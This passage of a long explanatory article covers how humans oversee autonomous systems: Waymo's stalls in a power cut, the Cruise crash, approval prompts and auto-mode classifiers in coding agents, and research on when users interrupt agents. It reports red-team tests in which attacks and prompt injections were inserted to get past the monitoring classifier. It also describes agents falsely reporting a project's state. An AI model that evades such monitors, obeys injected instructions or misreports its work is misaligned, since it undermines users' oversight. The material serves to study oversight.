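| 8:24 p.m. | The chief executive texts that all the locations Lurie reported are clear |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They had 1,593 "stoppage events", which the commission defines as stops of two minutes or more in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, seems to have counted each stop as a different car when it wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled.

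Waymo also points out that dark signals did not cause all of the stops, because the count includes cars held up by congestion or other drivers. The count is therefore a poor measure of how much Waymo blocked the streets. It could also understate the obstruction, because a three-minute stop counts the same as an hour-long one. At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo would not say how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

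In more than 96 per cent of the long stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the rest, at least 63 cars according to SFCTA. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* describes all 63 as stopped in intersections, whereas Waymo says its retrievals included some cars that had parked out of the way.

The harm to emergency services is less in doubt. SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. However, SFMTA, the city's transport agency, said in its own filing that the overall effect on emergency crews and traffic was difficult to measure.

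The city also had trouble telling Waymo about the blocked streets. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with the company's hotline for emergency services. The dispatchers knew which cars were in the way, but they too had to wait for Waymo's overloaded staff, so the mayor texted the chief executive.

Waymo suspended the service late, about 55 minutes after requests began to surge. Suspending it at noon would have been hard to justify, when the cars were operating adequately and people needed rides home. But even a suspension at 5 p.m. would not have cleared the streets at once. A car without a passenger has to find somewhere to park or cross more dark junctions on its way to the depot, and it may request help at each one.

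### How the queue grows

Suppose 40 agents are on duty and each request takes 30 seconds, so they can answer 80 requests a minute. If 200 arrive each minute, the queue grows by 120 a minute, and after ten minutes 1,200 requests are waiting. A new request will then wait 1,200 ÷ 80 = 15 minutes. Each further minute at this rate adds a minute and a half to the wait.

The queue also outlasts the surge. If requests fall back to a normal 40 a minute, the backlog shrinks by only 40 a minute and takes half an hour to clear. A ten-minute surge therefore slows answers for 40 minutes in total. In practice, a car waiting at a junction doesn't reach another one and make a second request, so the queue can't be longer than the number of cars on the road. With 829 cars and the same 40 agents, the longest possible wait would be about ten minutes.

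The true figures for 20 December must have been different. Waymo said in a blog post the following week, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every crossing had needed a confirmation and half of them had come within one hour, that would be about 58 requests a minute, which 40 agents could have handled at 30 seconds each. Either the checks took much longer, or fewer agents were free, or the cars were also sending many other kinds of question. Waymo has not published the number of requests or the time per answer, so outsiders cannot tell which.

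CBS News gives another explanation, that mobile phone service failed along with the power and the cars lost touch with their base. Waymo's filing doesn't mention this and attributes the delays to the volume of requests. Extra agents would help a car waiting in a queue but not one without a signal.

### Why a sensible request can do harm

On an ordinary evening, a car that asks for confirmation at one broken traffic light loses a few seconds, and someone may catch a mistake that would have caused a crash. Waymo said it had set up these checks out of caution when its fleet was smaller. They still made sense for any single car after the fleet grew.

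Each request also delays other cars. In the example, one extra request occupies one of 40 agents for 30 seconds, so it delays each request behind it by three quarters of a second. If 2,000 requests arrive behind it over the next ten minutes, it adds 25 minutes of waiting in total. Nothing prompts the car's software to consider this added waiting when it decides whether to ask for help.

Remote staff can look after so many cars only because the cars normally need help at different times. In a power cut, hundreds of them have the same problem at once. Cars waiting for help at a junction may then hold up traffic, leading other cars to request help getting round them. Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the stalling of Waymo's cars during a San Francisco power cut a failure of operational management, according to Mexico Business News'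 *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*.

### The Cruise crash: a fallback that began too soon

A car that did not wait for an answer would have avoided the queue. But a car that acts before anyone has looked can cause harm, as an earlier crash in the same city shows.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over. The robotaxi then drove towards the kerb with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet before anyone at Cruise understood that she was there. Regulators then withdrew Cruise's permit and the company eventually closed, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over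 robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

Waiting would have done very little harm at that moment. The car would have blocked a lane for perhaps a minute or two while an agent looked at the pictures or a bystander shouted. In the power cut, by contrast, the harm from waiting grew with every minute, and for most cars an agent probably had little to discover.

It seems a car should stay still after a collision and keep moving at a dark signal, but to do so it must recognize which situation it is in. Cruise's car had misread its own crash. Cruise changed its software to keep cars stationary after crashes of this kind, but that rule still relies on the car to recognize the crash.

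### Asking less often

Waymo chose mainly to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark an area as having a power cut, so cars there request fewer confirmations at dark signals. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals also sets off an internal alert so managers can act sooner.

Dropping the checks risks allowing mistakes that agents would have caught. If agents prevented one bad crossing in every 1,000, dropping all the checks would allow seven on a day with 7,000 crossings. Some signals in a marked area may still be working, and police officers may be directing traffic at other intersections, as they did in San Francisco that night.

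Remote agents make mistakes too, which weakens the case for keeping every check. The senator's report cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that passed a school bus displaying its stop sign, after relying on wrong information from a remote agent. The companies had all assured the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. During a surge, a remote agent who has approved a hundred dark junctions in a row may also check the next one less carefully, much as users of coding agents do when they see too many approval prompts.

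Marking power cuts also deals with only one cause. Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* that Waymo's cars made holiday traffic in San Francisco worse on 4 July 2026, and that Lurie took the matter up with the state. Koopman wants companies to prove that their cars could cope with an earthquake, which might bring down buildings and phone masts as well as traffic lights.

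### A default after a time limit

A car could also wait for a set time and then act on its own. The Electric Elves' rule suggests that it should stop waiting sooner when replies become slower, provided its own decision is good enough. At a dark traffic signal, it could treat the intersection as a four-way stop and cross slowly, or it could pull over.

Several companies told the senator's office that their cars already pull over in many cases if they cannot reach an agent in time. A car with no phone signal has to rely on some default action. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that Waymo's cars could have pulled over without a connection, and he blamed regulators for requiring a connection.

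Neither crossing after a time-out nor pulling over is a safe default everywhere. A car asks for help because it is unsure, so the crossings it makes after a time-out will include some of its worst judgements. Pulling over can also cause harm, and the Cruise car was doing so when it dragged the pedestrian. It also requires free space at the kerb, and hundreds of cars trying to pull over at once could block side streets that emergency crews need.

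A two-minute time limit would also release no car until two minutes had passed. The limit would have to be shorter for a car stopped in a junction than for one in a quiet lane, so choosing it would again depend on how the car interprets the scene.

### More staff for surges

Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, argues that the government should require backup staff for catastrophic failures. In the queue example, keeping up with 200 requests a minute would take 100 agents instead of 40. If the other 60 arrived 20 minutes after the surge began, 2,400 requests would already be waiting. The 100 agents could only keep up with new requests, so the queue would stay at 2,400 and everyone would wait 12 minutes until the surge ended. With 120 agents, clearing the queue would take an hour.

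Backup staff therefore have to be available almost at once, and in greater numbers than the surge requires. They would have little to do on most days. Keeping them available is expensive, and Bainbridge's warning about operators who seldom practise also applies to them.

A bill before the California Legislature, SB 1246, would require at least one remote worker for every three robotaxis. The 829 cars that drove through the power cut would require 277 workers, almost four times the number Waymo has on duty for its whole fleet. If each request took 30 seconds, they could answer 554 a minute, far more than the surge in the example. But a fixed ratio would also make companies pay for that many workers on quiet nights, even if their cars had improved and rarely needed help. SFMTA made a less specific demand, that companies' duties increase with the size of their fleets.

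Sorting the queue by urgency would cost less. If agents answer requests in order of arrival, a car blocking a fire engine may wait behind hundreds that are merely late. Waymo told the March hearing that it had introduced a form of triage. Triage requires someone to know which cars are doing harm, and *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* (Zhou, 2026) describes state rules that address this. The rules, which California's Department of Motor Vehicles approved in April 2026, require robotaxi companies to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. They also let those officials set electronic boundaries to keep the cars out of an area, so firefighters no longer have to depend on an agent's advice to each car.

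### Longer takeovers, but fewer of them

The load on remote staff also depends on how long they stay with a car after stepping in. In *AURA*, Ma, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in a simulation of a pavement delivery robot. They replayed video of 29 difficult scenes and used software to judge five times a second whether the robot's planned path would hit something or go the wrong way. Each time the software judged that a person was needed, they assumed a takeover of fixed length. The table shows their results converted to takeovers per minute.

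| Assumed length of each full takeover | Takeovers per minute | Share of time under human control |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 17.9 | 6.0% |
| 1 second | 9.1 | 14.9% |
| 2 seconds | 7.0 | 22.4% |
| 3 seconds | 5.9 | 28.0% |

When takeovers lasted longer, there were fewer of them, because a person who was still in control dealt with the next problem before it could trigger another request. The share of time under human control more than quadrupled, so the intervention required fell, as Ma and colleagues describe it, only when measured by the number of takeovers.

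In another version, the operator could draw a path on the robot's camera view and let the robot drive, taking full control only when the robot was at risk of crashing. The human share then rose much less, from 4.5 to 9.7 per cent. The two versions resemble remote driving and remote assistance, and the result favours assistance.

No people took part in the simulated takeovers, so the figures leave out the time an operator needs to understand the scene. If that took 2 seconds each time, she would spend about 39 seconds of every minute on takeovers if they were the shortest ones, and about 29 seconds if they were the 3-second ones. Longer takeovers would then save her time as well as interrupt her less.

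Waymo's agents might save time in a similar way by clearing a car for several dark junctions at once. If a 60-second check covered five junctions, each would take 12 seconds of an agent's time instead of 30, and the 40 agents in the example could handle 200 junctions a minute instead of 80. But the agent would approve four of the five before the car reached them, and could not know whether a police officer or a fire engine would be there when the car arrived.

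## When users interrupt coding and web agents

An AI agent sends its questions to the person who gave it the task, who is often busy with something else, while a robotaxi sends its questions to staff whose job is to answer them. The agent's user can check each action before the agent takes it, or let the agent run and interrupt if something looks wrong. Checking each action lets her stop a harmful one before it does damage, if she recognizes it. An interruption usually comes after the agent has made a mistake, but letting the agent run spares her dozens of questions about actions that were fine.

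### How an agent works through a task

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The agent's language model reads the request and proposes an action, such as opening a file. A program on her computer carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which proposes the next action. The agent may find the faulty function, edit it, run the test and read the error message before it reports back. A web agent follows the same cycle, but works from a screenshot and a text outline of the page, and mostly clicks and types.

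Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent. In a typical session, the user and the agent took about four turns each, and each user prompt set off around 10 actions on average, sometimes more than 100. Users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 per cent of the decisions about how to do it. A user who approved every action would therefore answer about 40 approval requests a session, mostly about decisions that users usually leave to the agent.

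### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, examined how oversight changes as people gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions the figure was over 40 per cent. Interruptions increased too, from 5 per cent of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9 per cent among experienced users. (A turn here lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.)

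Anthropic's explanation for both increases is that new users check actions beforehand, so they rarely need to stop the agent, while experienced users let it work and step in when it needs redirecting. The company takes this as a sign that experienced users are still paying attention. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* says the same figures show that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both readings are fair, because the interruption rate nearly doubled but about ten turns in eleven still ran uninterrupted.

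The increase may partly reflect longer turns, which give users more to interrupt. In the study of 400,000 sessions, novices' prompts led to about 5 actions each and experts' prompts to about 12. If new and experienced users differed by the same amount, the interruption rate would fall with experience from about 1 per 100 actions to about 0.75. This comparison is rough because the study rated how well people understood the task, not how long they had used the tool. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and Claude Code started everyone on manual approval at the time.

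Most turns leave little time to interrupt, since the median lasted about 45 seconds. But the longest turns grew quickly. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, before falling somewhat. Someone supervising a 45-minute turn has much the same job as Bainbridge's control-room operators, with little to do but watch a reliable machine.

The agent also stops on its own to ask questions. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted it. The table gives the most common reasons for each kind of stop.

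| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to carry on alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
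| To get approval before acting | 11% | They had changed the requirements | 5% |

An agent that asks more questions on harder tasks seems able to detect, to some degree, when it is likely to be wrong. But Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

### Why the logs cannot show good timing

A usage log records when a user stopped the agent and what she typed next, but not when she noticed a problem or what the agent would have done uninterrupted.

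Suppose she stops the agent after three minutes to tell it that the project uses a different database. If it had been writing code for the wrong database since the first minute, she was two minutes late. If it was about to open the file that names the database, she was early. The log entry is the same in both cases, a technical correction. The users who stopped a slow agent are just as hard to judge, because some will have waited too long for a program that had frozen and others will have stopped one that was about to finish. (The next section's switching model deals with that choice.)

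Logs don't record the interventions that should have happened but didn't. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 a session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff probably needed to step in less often, but interventions could also have fallen because people had stopped looking. Anthropic used Claude to classify the sessions and the reasons for stopping, and privacy rules prevented researchers from checking the conversations by hand.

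Researchers could learn more by copying a project at each interruption, letting the agent continue in the copy, and comparing the results. This is practical for code, but harder for a web agent that may already have sent an e-mail or placed an order.

### What a 97 per cent approval rate means

In August 2026 Anthropic made automatic approval the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. It explains why in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In auto mode, a separate automatic check, called a classifier, reviews each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. The agent then looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking for manual approval. In an October update to the post, Anthropic announced the same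 default for most of its other Claude apps.

The company's main argument is that people have stopped reading the prompts. Users approve 97 per cent of them, but reject 39 per cent of the whole plans Claude presents for approval.

An approval rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully users review prompts. Suppose 5 of 1,000 prompts are for dangerous commands. A careful user might reject those 5 and 25 harmless commands she doesn't like, while a careless user might approve the 5 and reject 30 others because they are slow or unnecessary. Both would approve 97 per cent of the prompts. If nearly all the commands are safe, a careful reviewer should approve nearly all of them, and Anthropic agrees that most are probably safe. The comparison with plans shows that users do object to some of what they are asked to approve, but a plan contains far more to disagree with than a request to run the tests.

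Users' settings are better evidence that they find the prompts a burden. By June 2026, 62 per cent of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks turned off. Without automatic review, many users would therefore probably have had no review at all.

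### Comparing people with the classifier

To measure attention directly, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew the researchers were evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did nothing harmful. Anthropic then tested auto mode on the same commands.

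| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, while auto mode caught 89 per cent. Having a person check everything auto mode allowed would have stopped only 6 more. Testers also got worse as a session went on, catching about 17 per cent early and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This is the decline we would expect from false alarms and the old vigilance experiments.

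This is strong evidence that people miss dangerous commands when they have to approve many safe ones, but weaker evidence of how many a developer would miss in her own work. The testers had less reason to read carefully because none of their own projects were at risk.

The result also doesn't show how often auto mode blocks safe commands. That rate matters because a classifier that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053 and been useless. Anthropic's post does not give it, and the closest figure comes from a customer, the payroll company Gusto, where about 10 per cent of sessions included a block.

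The company's comparison of real sessions is harder to interpret. It had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, assessing how much harm each contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

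These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they could differ even if the two modes were equally harmful. Suppose people ran the same number of sessions in each mode, and 24 in each were seriously harmful. If the system flagged 380 manual sessions and 1,000 auto sessions, the shares would be 6.3 and 2.4 per cent. Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

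### Tests by outside researchers

Anthropic was judging its own product, and it benefits when customers leave its agents running for longer, but it also commissioned some outside tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organization, inserted artificial attacks into recordings of coding sessions. The classifier missed 12 per cent of them at first and 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs tested three Claude models against 72 prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in web pages or other material to hijack an agent. It tried each injection ten times on each model, and none succeeded in auto mode. With permission checks turned off, the average success rate was still only 0.09 per cent, or about 2 attacks in 2,160, so the models resisted nearly all the attacks even without auto mode. Neither test compared auto mode with a person.

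*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a Singapore Management University study that Anthropic did not commission, compared six existing approval systems, including Anthropic's auto mode, with one the researchers built. Each of the six allowed harm in at least 14.8 per cent of tasks on one benchmark and at least 35.3 per cent on another, in which the harm was hidden in a tool that an innocent-looking command would run. The researchers used other companies' models for both the agent and auto mode's classifier, so their results do not measure the product that Anthropic's customers use.

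Their explanation of the weakness also applies to users at approval prompts. A command to clear out old build files may delete only those files in one project and the entire source code in another, depending on instructions stored in the project, so anyone who sees only the command can't tell which it will do. Wu and colleagues' system first runs each command in an isolated copy, shows a reviewing model what changed, and undoes the changes if the reviewer objects. This reduced the harm to 6.7 and 7.8 per cent on the two benchmarks. It works only while the effects stay inside the copy, since the system can't undo something like a sent message.

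Cursor, another maker of coding tools, uses a similar approach. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, report that its classifier can open the relevant files before deciding, that it blocks around 4 per cent of the actions it reviews, and that the user is interrupted at least once in about 7 per cent of chats. This too is a company's account of its own product. The figures show how rarely the system interrupts people, but not how many dangerous actions it lets through.

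### Four ways of working with a web agent

A less intrusive agent might learn when its user is likely to step in, and ask only then. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, collected data for predicting when users step in. They asked 20 people aged 20 to 30, all familiar with AI agents, to each do 20 web tasks with an agent in Chrome. Half the tasks, such as finding a return flight from Phoenix to Miami for under $2,000, came from an existing benchmark, and the participants chose the rest. The agent highlighted each action before taking it, and the user could let it proceed, pause it, or take over and later hand back control.

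The researchers recorded 400 tasks and reported 2,748 actions by the agent and 1,476 by people. Their per-task averages imply only about 500 human actions, and they do not explain the difference. People stepped in to correct mistakes, to add preferences they had not thought to mention, and to help the agent with awkward parts of websites, such as drop-down menus.

For each person, Guo and colleagues calculated how often she intervened, what share of the work she did, how far into a task she tended to act, and how often she handed control back. A standard clustering program then sorted the 20 people into four groups.

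| Style | How often they intervened | What they did after stepping in |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Rarely or never | Left nearly everything to the agent |
| Takeover | Seldom, and usually late | Tended to finish the task themselves |
| Hands-on | Often, and fairly late | Alternated with the agent |
| Collaborative | Selectively, and earlier | Nearly always handed control back |

The researchers told the program to find four groups, and with 20 people the average group has only five members. The styles are therefore better read as a description of these participants than as four established types of user. The differences still matter for timing, because a late question does little harm to a user who would have finished the job herself but wastes the time of one who would have made a quick correction and handed back control.

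### Predicting the next intervention

Guo and colleagues then trained language models to predict, before each of the agent's actions, whether the user would step in. Each model took the task history, the current page and the proposed action as input, and output whether the agent should ask the user or continue. The researchers trained the models on 1,247 steps and tested them on another 251. They left out the hands-off users, who provided no interventions to learn from.

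They report that training improved accuracy by 61.4 to 63.4 percentage points over the untrained models. Accuracy is the share of steps on which the prediction matched what the user did. For Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, it rose from 23.9 to 85.3 per cent. The scores imply the following counts for the 37 steps where users intervened and the 214 where they didn't.

| Predictor | Interventions predicted, out of 37 | False alarms, out of 214 | Accuracy |
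|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict no intervention | 0 | 0 | 85.3% |
| Gemma 27B before training | 34 | 188 | 23.9% |
| Gemma 27B after training | 8 | 8 | 85.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, without special training | 16 | 59 | 68.1% |

Before training, the model predicted an intervention at almost every step. Training mostly made it predict them less often, and it ended up with the same accuracy as a program that never predicts one. It is still more useful than that program, because half of the interventions it predicted happened. But it missed 29 of the 37 interventions, so an agent relying on it would not have asked for the user's input before any of those 29.

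The researchers recognized that accuracy was a poor guide, so they added a timing score. A model earns 1 point for predicting an intervention at the right step. Each earlier false alarm subtracts 0.2 times the square of its distance from that step, so an alarm one step early subtracts 0.2 points and an alarm three steps early subtracts 1.8. After conversion to a scale from 0 to 1, the trained Gemma scored 0.303 and Claude 4 Sonnet, which had no special training, scored 0.293. With only 37 interventions to predict, that lead means very little.

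Guo and colleagues also added a trained predictor to the web agent, so that it asked for help only when an intervention seemed likely. Sixteen people used it and rated it on six questions covering effort, control, speed and how well it matched their preferences. Their ratings averaged 36.8 per cent higher than those for the earlier agent, which the researchers describe as a rise in usefulness. Only four of the sixteen came from the original group, so most of the comparison is between different people. The study also does not show that the timing of the questions mattered, because it did not test an agent that simply asked less often, which might have pleased people just as much.

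A more basic difficulty is that the model learns when users step in, which may not be when they should. Even a perfect predictor would reproduce its users' delays and oversights. Suppose an agent selects the wrong travel date at step 3 and the user notices at step 6. The data would mark step 6 as the right time to ask, and a model that raised the alarm at step 3 would lose 1.8 points even though its warning was more useful. If the user never notices, the model learns that the mistake needed no intervention.

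The model could still save people some trouble, because it is easier to be asked at the moment they would have stepped in than to watch for that moment. To find mistakes that users miss, the model would need data on which actions led to failure, labelled by someone who knew how each task ended.

### Stepping in after progress stalls

An experiment on robot learning gives a clearer idea of what people wait for before they step in. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) had eight people supervise a simulated robot arm while it learned three tasks, such as lifting an object, and let them take control at any time. The researchers had separately trained a program to do each task well, and used it to estimate the value *V* of any situation, meaning how close it was to success.

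If people responded to individual mistakes, they would step in when the robot's action was much worse than the best one available. They did not. The robot's actions were about as good just before a takeover as at other times. What had changed was its recent progress,

*V*(now) − *V*(*k* steps ago)

which was lower before takeovers, for every participant. People apparently let a poor action pass and took over once the robot had stopped getting anywhere.

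A simple rule based on this finding predicts a takeover when progress falls below a threshold. It identified 61 per cent of takeovers in data not used to develop it, compared with 45 per cent for a rule based on the quality of the current action. Only 17.5 per cent of the takeovers predicted by the progress rule actually happened, so stalled progress explains at most part of people's timing. The participants may also have been following instructions. Teegavarapu and colleagues trained them beforehand in how to intervene, and describe them as stepping in when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress.

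Waiting for a stall makes sense with a robot that can try again, because it corrects many poor actions itself and someone who reacted to each one would interrupt constantly. Users of web and coding agents get similar cues. Guo and colleagues' participants stepped in when the agent got stuck in a loop, and slowness was the second most common reason for interrupting Claude Code. But an agent can delete the wrong database without slowing down first, and some of the incidents of 2025 and 2026 happened without a stall.

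After 30 per cent of human takeovers, the robot was further from its goal than before. This was partly because people sometimes had a different approach in mind from the one the robot was learning, such as grasping an object from the other side.

### When an interruption makes the agent fail

A user who interrupts an agent and then hands the work back relies on it to take account of what she said. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested six language models on this with 165 web tasks. They removed a necessary detail from each request and supplied it in a message 60 per cent of the way through the task. For comparison, they also ran each task without the message and judged the result against the full request.

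The messages mostly helped because they contained information the agent needed. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 22 tasks without the message and 91 with it. But it also failed some tasks with the message that it had completed without it.

| Model | Tasks completed without the message | Of these, failed with it | Extra tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 22 | 1 | 70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 | 4 | 55 |
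| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 3 | 52 |
| Qwen3 | 14 | 2 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 19 | 5 | 35 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 14 | 5 | 27 |

Across the six models, the agents completed 105 tasks without the message and failed 20 of those same tasks with it. The interruption may not have caused all of these failures, because a language model can complete a task once and fail it the next time with nothing changed. In the four tasks that Sonnet completed without the message but failed with it, it took about 22 more actions on average with the message than without it.

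In one task, the agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university and had already entered a starting point on the map when the user told it to start from somewhere else. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the form, so it reported times for the wrong journey. In the successful run, it went back, changed the form and recalculated. The MIT engineers faced the same kind of mismatch with their undersea arm.

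Interrupting a model while it is still reasoning may do more damage. Zou and colleagues cite *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, a 2025 study by Tsung-Han Wu and others, which found that performance dropped severely when users interrupted a model's reasoning or changed the problem partway through. Those experiments used self-contained problems, so they are weak evidence of how often a coding agent would fail in the same way.

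A user who spots a mistake still has reason to speak up, because an agent without the missing detail usually fails anyway. The web experiment did not compare these runs with ones in which the agent had the full request from the start, so it does not fully show how much is lost by speaking up late. A user who changes an instruction partway through can reduce the risk by naming the earlier work it affects, such as the starting point already on the map, and checking that the agent has changed that work before letting it continue.

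## A model of when to take work back from a coding agent

A user who has just corrected an agent has to decide how closely to check its next steps and whether to let it carry on alone. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, September 2026, revised in November) treats this as a mathematical problem. In their model, the answer depends on how recently the agent has made mistakes.

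In one of their examples, a coding agent worked on Azure SDK for Java, a Microsoft toolkit for programmers. After 5.3 minutes, the agent tried and failed to read a script using a path with an extra folder in it, although an earlier search had found the right location. At 8.4 minutes, it reported that the project had no authenticated setup for npm, a tool that installs JavaScript packages, although the source code it had inspected contained one.

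Yan and colleagues call the failed read an action error, which is an invalid action or one whose preconditions the agent has not met. The false report is a state error, which is a claim about the project that the evidence contradicts. The log doesn't show that the first error caused the second, but a supervisor who saw both might reasonably expect another.

### How an error raises the rate of later ones

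A Hawkes process is a mathematical description of events that come in clusters. Each event immediately raises the expected rate of further events, and the increase then fades, much as an earthquake makes aftershocks more likely for a while. Scientists have also applied it to infectious diseases, financial trading and gun violence, according to Ko, Zhang and Holbrook (2026), in *Scaling Hawkes Processes*. A common version, which *Hyper Hawkes Processes* (2025) sets out, is

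*λ*(*t*) = *μ* + Σ *α* exp[−*β*(*t* − *tᵢ*)]

Here *λ*(*t*) is the expected number of errors per minute at time *t*, and *μ* is the base rate. The sum runs over the earlier errors, at times *tᵢ*. Each error adds *α* to the rate, and *β* sets how fast that addition fades.

Suppose, using invented values, that *μ* is 0.02, *α* is 0.1 and *β* is one third. With this *β*, an increase shrinks to 37 per cent of its original size in 3 minutes. In the Azure session, the rate is 0.02 until the failed read raises it to 0.12. It fades to 0.056 by the time of the second error, the false report, which raises it to 0.156.

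A second project has code as good as this project's at minute 10, but its agent made its two errors more than an hour earlier. The expected rate is about 0.1 errors a minute in the first project and 0.02 in the second. The chance of at least one error in the next five minutes is 25 per cent in the first and 10 per cent in the second.

If careful checking cancels the effect of past errors, as Yan and colleagues assume, five minutes of checking would reduce the first project's risk from 25 to 10 per cent and hardly change the second's. A supervisor who looked only at code quality would treat the two projects alike.

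### Evidence that errors cluster

The coding sessions come from a set of 635,886 that Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLogs*, gathered from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In each session, an agent, nearly always GitHub's Copilot, worked on a request by itself. Yan and colleagues took sessions from five projects and kept 163 with complete enough records. These sessions contained 50 action errors and 111 state errors.

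They fitted two models to 85 of the sessions and tested them on the other 78, which contained 52 errors. The first was a Hawkes-type model in which either kind of error could affect the rate of both kinds. The second based the error rate on how long the session had been running and what kind of language model the agent used, but not on earlier errors.

They also used 950 runs from ODCV-Bench, a benchmark whose tasks set a goal that conflicts with a constraint. Twelve language models had made 9,017 decisions that the researchers could score, and 270 contained a technical failure, such as a call to run a command with no command in it. 111 of these failures followed an earlier one in the same run.

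The gains below are in nats, units of the natural logarithm of the probability that a model gave to what actually happened.

| Test | Gain from error history | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Coding sessions, timing of errors | 10.0 nats | 3.0 to 17.6 |
| Coding sessions, timing and type | 15.3 nats | 6.1 to 25.2 |
| Benchmark runs, per 1,000 decisions | 4.2 nats | 1.9 to 7.0 |

A gain of 10.0 nats over 52 errors means that the model with a memory gave the observed timing about 21 per cent more probability per error.

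The evidence from the coding sessions is thin. Only 8 of the 78 test sessions had more than one error. An earlier test on 26 sessions found a timing gain of 1.9 nats from using history, but the 95 per cent interval ran from −2.1 to 6.5, so history may not have helped. The 78-session test reused data the researchers had already explored, and they describe its results as exploratory.

The error labels are uncertain too. They come from what the paper calls "contextual assistant review", done after the sessions ended. The researchers dropped any session with an action or claim they could not settle, and only 86 of the 209 sessions in the latest round of review qualified. They warn that this selection limits how far the results generalize, and that their intervals do not include uncertainty about the labels.

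### Clustering without a chain of errors

Errors can cluster even if none of them leads to another. Suppose half of all sessions are easy and never produce an error, while the other half are hard and produce 0.1 errors a minute throughout. At the start of a session, before we know which kind it is, the expected rate is 0.05 errors a minute. After one error we know the session is hard, so the expected rate doubles to 0.1, although the session's actual rate hasn't changed.

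*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) identifies a similar confusion in research on whether agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Comparing results across tasks cannot distinguish a failure rate that changes during each task from one that differs between tasks. Toby Ord, whose work the paper discusses, first suggested that the rate was constant and later concluded that it falls.

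Idle time may add to the clustering. The 163 sessions average about six days, although a typical session in the full collection involves only about 46 tool calls, such as opening a file or running a command, so some agents must have sat idle for very long periods. An agent that has just made an error was recently at work, so it is more likely to make another soon than an idle agent is. The comparison model accounts for time since the start of the session, but not for when a particular agent was busy. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that changes in activity and differences in difficulty can both produce clusters.

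If one error leads to another, a supervisor who catches the first prevents some of the later ones. If the errors are only a sign that the task is hard, checking the last one thoroughly doesn't make the next less likely. She might still do well to take over in that case, because the task is hard for the agent.

### What the supervisor controls

The model has two modes. In one the agent works alone, and in the other a person directs the work with the AI's help. The person chooses how much to do and how much to check, and the model also sets how fast she takes over and how fast she hands the work back. Checking affects the error rate as follows:

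*λ* = *μ* + (1 − *e*)*H*

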